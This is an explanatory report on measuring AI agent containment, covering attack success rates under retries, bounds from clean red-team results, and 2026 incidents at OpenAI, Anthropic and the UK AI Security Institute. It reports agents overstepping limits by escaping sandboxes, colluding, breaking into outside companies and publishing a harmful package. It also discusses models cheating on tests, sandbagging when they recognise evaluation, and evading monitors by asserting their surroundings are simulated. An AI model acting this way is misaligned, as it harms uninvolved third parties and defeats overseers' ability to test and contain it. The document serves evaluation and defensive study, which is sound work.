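The calculation suggests that allowing retries without penalty can greatly overstate what a closely watched agent could do. Anthropic calls its own tests for Claude Opus 5 deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact target and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Dziemian and colleagues likewise treat their competition's success rates as an upper bound, since participants knew more about each scenario than a real attacker normally would. A firm that treated such a rate as the real-world risk might give up a useful agent because of an attack that the agent would never have had time to find.

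But the red team's retries may stand in for practice that the agent could get in other ways, and a test that bans retries would then understate the danger. For example, if the agent can run a copy of the monitor on the firm's test server, it could rehearse unobserved, and its first attempt on the real system may be the fiftieth version of the plan. Suppose rehearsal raises its chance of success on each attempt from 2% to 30%, and the monitor still catches half of the attempts. If the agent keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught, it succeeds 0.30/(0.30 + 0.50) = 37.5% of the time. A test that allowed one unrehearsed attempt would have put the figure at 2%.

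CAISI measured how much preparation can help human attackers. Together with the UK AI Security Institute, it developed new attacks on some of an agent's tasks, then tried them on tasks it had held back. The new attacks had an 81% success rate on those tasks, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The red team practiced before the scored attempts began, so a limit on only the scored attempts wouldn't have restricted that practice.

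Running many copies also weakens the argument from detection. If 100 copies each make one attempt at the same moment, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The monitor would almost certainly catch some of the others, but the customer records would already be gone. A slow response has a similar effect with a single copy. If staff read the alarms in the morning and the agent makes 20 attempts overnight, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 33%, however many attempts the monitor flags. But copies of one model may all try the same thing and fail in the same way, in which case 100 attempts are equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

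An agent might also learn from earlier cases, and a method that someone else has already perfected would spare it failed attempts of its own. It could find old incident reports in the firm's files, or its training data could include published accounts of attacks. In follow-up tests by Dziemian and colleagues, the attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on weaker models rarely worked on the stronger ones.

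Both positions can therefore be right about different deployments. If the agent runs as a single copy, can't reach the monitor's code and loses its access at the first alarm, a success on the fortieth try mostly shows the firm what to repair. If hundreds of copies run overnight with a test server available, the same success is a fairly realistic warning. The firm can put off choosing between the two rules until it knows which case it is in, by allowing retries and recording for every attempt whether an alarm went off and how soon someone could have acted on it. From that log, the firm can tell both that a gap exists and how likely the agent was to reach it before a shutdown.

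### What a report has to state

Readers need enough information to tell what a rate measures. For the forty attempts at the payments firm, the report might include these entries.

| Item | The firm's entry |
| --- | --- |
| Counting rule | One success in 40 attempts, and one target reached out of one |
| Limit on attempts | 40, which the firm set before the test |
| Relation between attempts | The red team revised each plan after the last result |
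| Feedback | Whether the monitor raised an alarm, but not why |
| Preparation | Full documentation, and no practice on a copy of the monitor |
| Refusals | The model refused in 12 further runs, which the 40 exclude |
| Alarms | The monitor flagged 31 of the 39 failures, and not the success |
| Response in deployment | Staff suspend all copies within ten minutes of an alarm |
| Judge | A count of records on the outside machine, which two engineers checked |

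A reader could not tell from the 2.5% rate alone whether the agent had a realistic chance. These entries show that the monitor caught about four in five failures, so a single agent working without rehearsal would probably have lost its access after one or two attempts. They also show that this conclusion would change if, for example, the agent had a copy of the monitor to practise on or an attack that took less than ten minutes.

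The report should give the date when the limit on attempts was set, because a firm that chooses the limit after the test can stop where the result looks best. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends setting the limits in advance and reporting the success rate at a series of them. *Fair ASR* (2026) does this for jailbreaks by giving every method the same number of calls to the model and plotting the success rate after each call, and it also reports the average number of calls used. The choice of limit can decide which attack looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues found that one method had a success rate of 64% against another's 32%, but 16% against 66% after they changed the number and arrangement of attempts.

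A containment report could add a curve for a simple attack that the red team repeats without improving it. If the simple attack does as well after forty attempts as the elaborate one, the retries explain the success better than the red team's skill does. When a firm compares two monitors, it should give the judge's error rate for each, since a difference in those errors could produce the whole gap between the monitors.

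Testers have to decide what to record before they start. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. They had to run their own experiments because the existing logs lacked the detail needed to recalculate the rates. If the payments firm saves only the number of successes, nobody can later work out how many of the failed attempts would have ended the deployment.

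## What a test with no successful attack proves

If the payments firm's red team makes 300 attempts to copy the invented customer records and all fail, the attack success rate is 0% under any counting rule, but that does not prove the agent could never copy the records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, and OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it.

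In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a test with no successful attack shows. Kaur works at the research arm of apisec, a company that sells automated security testing and could gain if AI developers decided they needed better attacks. However, the calculations are short enough to check by hand, and Kaur concedes that the mathematics is elementary and dates to a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand in a medical journal.

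### The rule of three

If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. If the safeguards do not fail in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate is about 3/*n*.

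The bound for 300 attempts is about 1%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses. At 1%, an agent that attempted a theft in each of a million tasks would succeed about 10,000 times. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the test doesn't rule out 10,000. Lowering the bound to 100 successes in a million would take 30,000 attempts without a success, or about six years at the red team's pace of 300 every fifteen working days.

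*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without complications. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example, which Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) rework in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, concerns a new contrast agent for X-rays. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one had caused none in 167. The rule puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. The old agent would also have caused no serious reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time.

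Winkler and colleagues object that the rule ignores what people knew before the trial. If doctors expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, they might reasonably put the upper limit at 0.11% after seeing the 167 patients. But the limit depends heavily on the starting assumption, and assumptions that statisticians commonly treat as neutral gave limits from almost zero to 1.8%. The payments firm has no older agent with a known theft rate, so it should publish the plain bound and argue separately for anything lower.

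A high estimate isn't cautious for every purpose, though. The newborn daughter of one of the three statisticians was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the rule of three was used for the false-positive rate, her chance of having the disorder was just under 2%, but the statisticians estimated about 5%. The firm would similarly take its first real alarm too lightly if its monitor had never raised a false alarm and it judged the real one using the upper bound on the false-alarm rate.

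### Comparing two failure rates

The rule of three considers one rate at a time. Kaur instead compares an unacceptable rate, *p*ᵤ, with an acceptable one, *p*ₛ, using a likelihood ratio:

Λ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*

Λ has the unacceptable rate in the numerator, unlike the ratio in the earlier comparison of red teams, so a smaller Λ is more reassuring and a Λ of 1 is no evidence. The odds that the system is unsafe after the test are the odds before it multiplied by Λ.

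| Clean trials | Rates compared | Chance of a clean result at the higher rate | At the lower rate | Λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 138 | 1% and 0.5% | 25% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 458 | 1% and 0.5% | 1% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 520 | 0.1% and 0.05% | 59% | 77% | 0.77 |

If the higher harm rate is 1%, 138 clean trials halve its odds and 458 cut them to a tenth. If it is 0.1%, even 520 clean trials barely change the odds, and someone who began with even odds would still give the higher rate a 44% chance.

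Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one because safety reports most often claim a 50% improvement. The 458 trials are therefore less reassuring than they sound, because they favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%, and 0.5% still allows 5,000 successes in a million attempts. The payments firm should decide what rate it would accept before calculating anything.

Kaur gives the name "evidential ceiling" to the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. If the budget allows *N* trials, the acceptable rate is *r* times the unacceptable one, and Λ must fall to a chosen threshold *τ*, a clean result can be strong enough only for unacceptable rates above roughly

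*p*_min ≈ −ln *τ* / [*N*(1 − *r*)].

With *r* = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, the limit is about one in 72,000 for 100,000 trials and about one in 217 for the firm's 300 attempts. For rarer failures, the firm needs another kind of evidence, such as a network design that leaves the agent no route to an outside machine.

The threshold should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If deploying an unsafe system is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the odds are even before testing, Kaur's rule requires Λ to fall to 0.01. That takes 915 clean trials if the unacceptable rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

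Kaur's most surprising claim is that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. The arithmetic is right for 520 trials and failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, but both results favour the lower rate. A clean result does so by about 14 to 1 and one failure by about 7 to 1, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average. The comparison is useful for common, minor harms. If one failure means losing the whole customer database, the firm mainly needs to know whether it can happen, and Kaur agrees that a reproduced failure settles this in a way no clean result can.

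### Why one good attack can outweigh thousands of weak ones

The same formula works for a full red-team campaign, with the campaign's chances of breaking an unsafe system and a safe one in place of the two harm rates. In Kaur's example these chances are 0.9 and 0.1, so the campaign fails 10% of the time against the unsafe system and 90% of the time against the safe one. A single failed campaign therefore gives a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A tester would need about 4,400 clean results to get as much evidence from prompts that cause harm 0.1% of the time on an unsafe system and 0.05% on a safe one.

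A high success rate against unsafe systems doesn't by itself make a failed campaign strong evidence of safety. If a campaign has a 0.9 chance of succeeding against an unsafe system and a 0.85 chance against a safe one, it is two thirds as likely to fail against the unsafe system as against the safe one. Five such failures together provide less evidence than one failed campaign in the first example. If both chances are 0.9, a failed campaign provides no evidence.

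The strength of a failed attack as evidence depends on the ratio between the red team's chances of failing against good safeguards and against weak ones. Kaur instead attributes it to the difference between the team's chances of success. If the team has a 0.99 chance of beating weak safeguards and a 0.5 chance of beating good ones, a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the safeguards are good by 50. With chances of 0.5 and 0.01, the difference is the same, but the odds are multiplied by only about 2. A firm that hopes to report a clean result should therefore look for a red team that almost never fails against weak safeguards, even if it sometimes beats good ones.

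These chances are invented, and real ones are hard to measure. For the first, Kaur recommends a positive control, a trial on a reference system known to be unsafe. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their attacks work on them. The payments firm could plant a different known weakness in each of ten copies of its control setup and have a separate team attack each copy. If nine teams found the weakness in their copy, the estimate would be 90%. But ten trials are too few to rule out a true chance as low as 56%, in which case a failed campaign would raise the odds that the setup is safe by a factor of two instead of nine. The planted weaknesses might also be easier to find than real ones.

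The second probability is harder to measure because nobody can give the red team a system that is certain to be safe. The firm can estimate an upper limit for it instead, which errs towards understating the evidence.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a control for monitors similar to Anthropic's tests with models instructed to carry out a hidden task. Such an experiment measures what the oversight can detect under controlled conditions, not how well it works in everyday use.

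### How many trials were there?

The 1% bound for the payments firm assumed 300 independent attempts. If two people made all of them over fifteen days, revising each plan after seeing the previous result, the attempts were not independent. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial and warns that counting the attempts separately is the easiest way to misuse the formulas in the evaluator's favour.

The rule of three is too rough for small numbers of trials. After *n* clean campaigns, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For one clean campaign the bound is 95%, so that campaign alone can't rule out that a fresh one would succeed 95% of the time. Five clean campaigns lower the bound to 45%, and ten to 26%. Each has to start from scratch with different people and no shared notes, so ten would be expensive. Positive controls are useful because a campaign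 known to find most weaknesses doesn't need many repetitions.

A fixed list of attacks can have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the 300 attempts were variations on 12 basic attacks, 25 of each, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4. The test is then equivalent to about 88 independent trials, which raises the bound from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

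*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that failures can be concentrated in a few prompts and models. With three responses to each prompt, 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model produced no failures, while a small number produced most of the failures. A clean result may therefore depend on whether the testers happened to include one of the weak prompts. The firm would usually learn more from trying a new kind of attack than from repeating an old one. Published results rarely let readers check whether trials were independent. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of failures and trials, and no information about dependence between trials.

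### A model that recognises the test

If the red team uses the deployed model to plan and carry out its attacks, and that model is hostile, the trials can depend on each other completely. The model may realise that the firm is testing its safeguards and attack badly on purpose so that the firm will trust them, in which case all 300 failures would follow from one decision.

Let *s* be the chance that a hostile model recognises the test at the start and holds back throughout. If it doesn't, each attempt on weak safeguards succeeds with chance *q*. The chance of a clean result despite weak safeguards is then

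*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)^*n*.

This never falls below *s*, however large *n* becomes. If *s* is 20%, a clean result can favour sound safeguards by at most 5 to 1, whether the red team makes 300 attempts or 300,000. Kaur makes the same point with a theorem from information theory: if everything the testers observe depends on one choice by the model, they cannot learn more than that choice reveals. Human attackers who plan and carry out the attacks themselves avoid this problem, but they may be less skilled than the model.

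*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proves that an average score cannot reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests and in deployment. The proof compares a model that always shows some behaviour in tests and never in deployment with one that shows it half the time in both. Averaged equally over the two settings, both models score 50%. In another example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below a limit of 10%. If scheming is 20 percentage points more common in deployment, the rate there is 25%. The 20-point gap is an assumption, but if it existed, a score of 0% in tests would be just as misleading.

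Models sometimes recognise tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic research that examined a model's internals and found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour, which is direct evidence that recognising a test can improve a model's score.

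The UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage. An automated judge flagged a few cases, but people reviewed a sample and considered every case in it a false alarm. Two of the models refused many of the tasks, which left fewer results. When the models reasoned before acting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the testers could not read its reasoning, so they may have missed it.

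Souly and colleagues built a simulated workplace in which models could hardly distinguish ordinary coding tasks from real ones. Models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, largely because the stakes were unusually high. Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less if real high-stakes work would make the model equally suspicious, since it would then behave the same way in both settings. This argument is reasonable as long as deployment doesn't give the model a clue that the situation is real. They acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that it wouldn't be caught.

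*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model afterwards whether it was in a test does not show whether it had recognised the test while it was working. Testers learn more by giving the model the same task with and without clues, such as an obviously invented customer name, and measuring whether its behaviour changes. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend removing suspected clues one at a time and also comparing test behaviour with behaviour under realistic deployment conditions. Replaying a past episode with different information about the setting can also help. If the model attacks equally well in all these versions, the firm has a reason to choose a lower *s* that it could not get from more attempts in the original environment.

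### A red team that missed the weakness

Even an honest red team may fail because it lacks skill, time or access. For a medical trial with no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. The rule of three uses only the number of patients, or here the number of attempts, so it gives the payments firm the same bound for 300 careful attempts as for 300 clumsy ones.

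Suppose red teams like the one the firm hired find a planted weakness only 30% of the time and never break a sound control setup. They would then fail 70% of the time against weak safeguards and every time against sound ones, so a failed campaign is only about 1.4 times as likely if the safeguards are sound. Planting different kinds of weakness would show the firm which kinds its red team tends to miss. If the team finds faulty permissions but misses gaps in the monitor, the firm should bring in someone who knows monitors before it relies on the result.

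Readers also need a list of what the red team tried, because a test with no successful attack is evidence only about the parts the team attacked. Three days after publishing its April risk report, Anthropic clarified that the red-teaming had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. The other components need their own tests, and then the whole system needs one, because an attacker might exploit the connections between components.

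### When the deployment changes

Kaur shows that a test with no successful attack places no upper limit on the harm rate in deployment unless there is some reason to think the test resembles deployment. Prompts from two popular safety benchmarks resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user questions. The user questions were mostly ordinary, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

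Small changes can have large effects. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, AI agents played 33,924 games in groups of three, using seven models. Changing only the rule for which agent was eliminated when the group missed its target shifted the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points for every model. For one model, naming the agent that would bear the loss raised that agent's elimination rate from 22% to 81%, although the payoffs were identical. These games are far simpler than a company's network, but they are a good reason not to assume that an apparently minor change in an agent's instructions is harmless.

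After such a change, the payments firm could rerun a sample of the old attacks and add new ones aimed at whatever changed. For instance, if the agent gains access to a messaging tool, the firm should test whether the agent can use it to leak customer records, because none of the 300 earlier attempts could have used that tool.

Deployment records can provide evidence that a test cannot, about how often the agent attempts an attack. If the agent completes a million tasks and the monitor detects no attempted theft, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 attempts per million tasks, assuming that the tasks are independent and the monitor would have caught every attempt. If the monitor would have caught only 80% of attempts, the bound rises to 3.75 per million. These records don't show whether the safeguards would stop an attack, and an agent waiting for a better opportunity would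 leave the same record.

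## Two test environments meant to be sealed, at OpenAI and Anthropic

Any calculation about a clean result assumes that the test ran in the environment the testers described. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that this was untrue of some tests of their models' hacking skills. The companies had planned to measure only capability. But models got out of environments that staff believed were sealed and into other organisations' computer systems, so the tests also showed how well the safeguards worked.

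### OpenAI's test and the intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs such tests before it releases a model, to decide which safeguards the model needs. It switches off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking work, because they would hide what the model can do. The sandbox was therefore the main protection against harm.

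Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and a controlled way to install software. OpenAI's staff had tested the sandbox beforehand, and OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" when it disclosed the incident on 21 July. But the sandbox had an unknown flaw, and agents were reaching the internet by 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for ways to pass the test. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had been in contact, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

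Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion on its systems. It stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data had been affected. On 19 July OpenAI's security staff followed up an alarm about unusual account activity and found the agents. A day later they found evidence that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

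The Decoder reports that a week or more passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation, but the chronology in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) starts much earlier. Agents in a training run had gained unintended internet access by 26 May, eight weeks before OpenAI made the connection, and an internal team saw some of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

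In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team repaired the weaknesses it found. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. A day later, agents were on the internet again through a different flaw. The leaders handling the July response had not understood the significance of what the internal team had seen in May, so they focused on repairing individual weaknesses without asking whether the sandbox could contain these models at all.

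OpenAI has since shut down the internal research model behind most of the attack and put two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk sandboxes. It is also developing tools that use its own models to attack the sandboxes regularly, because a single check becomes outdated as staff change the systems. Monitors now read the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model involved in the incident, whenever it can use tools in training or testing. OpenAI had such monitors before July but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI improved its review methods knowing what had happened, so the estimate may overstate what the monitors could have done in July.

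The new rules for responding to alarms would probably have made more difference on 27 June than a better monitor. They specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alarms, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June run continued because nobody thought there was a good enough reason to stop it. Under the new rules, responders would have been expected to pause it by default, provided that OpenAI rated the alarm as one of the most severe.

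### Anthropic's search through its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that they occurred in environments built by Irregular, an outside partner whose staff had also helped to rank the field's security priorities.

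In each test, the model received a fictional scenario and had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine. Anthropic's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in another of Irregular's tests.

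| Model | What it did | Why it stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after its target became unreachable | It used up its computing allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs | The company's system stopped responding, in the run Anthropic studied most closely |
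| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system after its target shut down | It recognised a real company |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed | The session timed out |

No safeguard ended any of these attacks. The active work in each run took about 10 to 34 hours, so a person or program watching live would have had plenty of time to intervene.

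The first search covered the 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents across six runs. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with an open connection that the first search had not covered. These contained the fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of tests unrelated to hacking. It first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and no others of similar or greater severity.

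Finding the four known incidents again is a small positive control, like attacking a system with a planted weakness. A search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from one partner's environments, so they are weak evidence of how well the search would detect an incident that looked different. Still, the wider search is much better evidence than the first because it did not depend on Anthropic knowing which environments were open. METR (2026) also did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked outside parties.

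### One seal that broke and one that never existed

The statement that agents had no internet access was true at OpenAI until the agents broke the sandbox, but it was never true at Anthropic, so the two failures call for different checks.

Anthropic would have found its problem if, before the run, someone had tried to open an outside web page from every machine the model could reach. Testing only the model's own machine would not have been enough, because in one incident the model's route to the internet ran through the machines it had been told to attack. At OpenAI, the same test would have correctly shown that there was no direct connection, but to find the flaw, staff would have had to attack the sandbox with something about as capable as the models inside it.

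Even a successful check of this kind soon goes out of date. OpenAI's sandbox had passed its tests, but agents broke it, then broke it again after staff repaired it. After the first break, the belief that it had "no internet access" applied only to an earlier state of the system. Repairing the known flaw removed one route but was little evidence that no others existed.

A test record should describe how the testers checked each setting. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the record describes the environment or only what someone intended. When two organisations build and run a test together, each can assume that the other has checked. The payments firm might record that its test network has no outside connection. It should add that an engineer tried to connect from each machine on the morning of 2 March, that every attempt failed, and that a program repeats the check each hour. If the check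 fails halfway through the test, the firm will know which results it can still use.

Reviewing a sample of transcripts afterwards is a poor substitute. The open connection was much easier to find than the rare harm that followed from it. The six runs in Anthropic's first three incidents made up about one in 23,500 of the runs it searched. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of them.

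An unverified setting also makes the measurement unreliable. A model that can look up answers online may score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure. In a containment test, an unknown connection could turn the red team's theft of invented records into an attack on someone else's computer.

### What Anthropic asks of outside testers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) lists practices for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. Anthropic has asked all of them to commit to the list and follows it internally. Its general reasons are that the models in these tests lack filters that ordinary customers' models have, and that the tests encourage models, over many thousands of runs, to be persistent and inventive in getting round obstacles.

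**Default isolation.** The model should work in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. Its only outside connection should be to the service that runs the model, with the access keys for that service kept outside the sandbox. Testers should verify all this before every evaluation. Anthropic calls for these measures because it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, so one mistake was enough to break containment. If a test does need the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope. Testers had allowed internet access in a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute.

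**Checks before the run.** Before the capability test, testers should run a small containment test in which the model examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise closely, with the internet disconnected and ideally a second sandbox around the first.

Anthropic recommends doing these checks at length because evaluations may involve thousands of runs. If a model would find a way out in one run in a thousand, ten trial attempts would reveal the problem only about 1% of the time, but 5,000 evaluation runs would almost certainly include an escape. The checks would also be misleading if the model held back in its attempts.

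Testers should confirm that each task has a solution, because a model that cannot complete its task often looks for another way to succeed. OpenAI's incident supports this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

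This practice is hard to follow for the most difficult tests, because nobody may know whether the task is possible. A solvable task can also become impossible during the run. Anthropic's internal research model lost its target because the machine was set to shut down after 24 hours, and the early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. Opus 4.6 then tried to give up, but a faulty setting blocked the command. It tried to give up seven more times before the session ended.

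Giving the model a working way to end a broken task might therefore prevent more harm than a check at the start. Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the point where it found that its target was gone, adding an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model gave up within four steps every time. When Anthropic replayed the run from a later point, after the model had begun to consider whether its surroundings were real, it gave up within ten steps only 40% of the time.

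The prompt should list the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. It should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. In the four incidents that claim was false, which may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real. An instruction still applies even if the testers are wrong about the environment.

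But instructions can lose their effect during long runs. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder to use only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came right before its next action, but 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. One sentence at the beginning is unlikely to be enough for a run of nearly 2,000 actions.

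A monitor given the permitted scope should track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live. If the model goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests live, but it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, when any harm to an outside company had already happened.

Access to the model's reasoning can help a monitor, but it can also mislead it. Anthropic ran an existing monitor, designed to review work afterwards, on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions. The model had written repeatedly that everything around it was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic's newer blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in all the incidents tested, but Anthropic built them after those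 incidents. Testers could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, so that a persuasive explanation does not mislead both.

### Was it the setup or the models?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks. Anthropic argued that the models had followed their instructions and had reasonably assumed that real systems were simulated, because they had been told in the prompt that there was no internet access.

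By September, Anthropic had changed its mind about how reasonable this was. It regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now thought the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion let them continue, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task.

The best evidence of bias is that Mythos 5 judged the same information differently in isolation and during the run. When separate copies of the model saw each result on its own, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly identified incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise signs that the systems were real, so the false prompt cannot fully explain why it rarely did so during the run. Adding more signs made little difference to what it did. Only a direct statement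 that a system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package there, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do so.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had agreed to take part. When Anthropic replayed the run unchanged, the model acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. When Anthropic added an explicit note that access was prohibited, the model never did so.

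That result supports blaming the setup, because a clearer instruction changed the outcome while the model stayed the same. In later experiments, OpenAI similarly found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and harness from its public products.

Changing the model while keeping the setup fixed also makes a large difference. Anthropic simulated a hacking test whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These models took such actions only when they had concluded, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake, so the percentages may not predict what they would do to real systems. The gap between the models is more informative, since all of them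 faced the same kind of scenario.

The independent evidence on OpenAI's incident covers only the models. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, and that many had been given impossible tasks. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, explains that the investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were. Outside advisers hired by OpenAI helped validate its key findings, but there is no comparable independent report on the setup. The models had shown other signs of trouble. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often in METR's tests that METR could not confidently assess its abilities.

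OpenAI and Anthropic now accept that the setup and the models both contributed, and the experiments support this. Dividing the blame into percentages makes little sense, because changing either one could have prevented much of the harm. But a containment test has to put more weight on the setup, because a hostile model would ignore a scope reminder and would not use an exit. Of Anthropic's five practices, only isolation, checks on that isolation and live monitoring would still help against such a model.

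The distinction is also less clear earlier in the models' development. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 flawed environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this version attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. A badly built training environment can therefore produce a model that behaves badly in a test environment.

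Anthropic made one such decision knowingly. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting legitimate limits. It released the version without the exercises, partly because staff found it more usable and partly because Anthropic suspected the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

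## The UK AI Security Institute's test with internet access switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their hacking tests offline. In July 2026, some of AISI's agents used that access against people who had nothing to do with the test.

### The July test

The institute wanted to measure how well models can hack. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff were comparing an existing network with a new one and ran seven models 122 times in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35.

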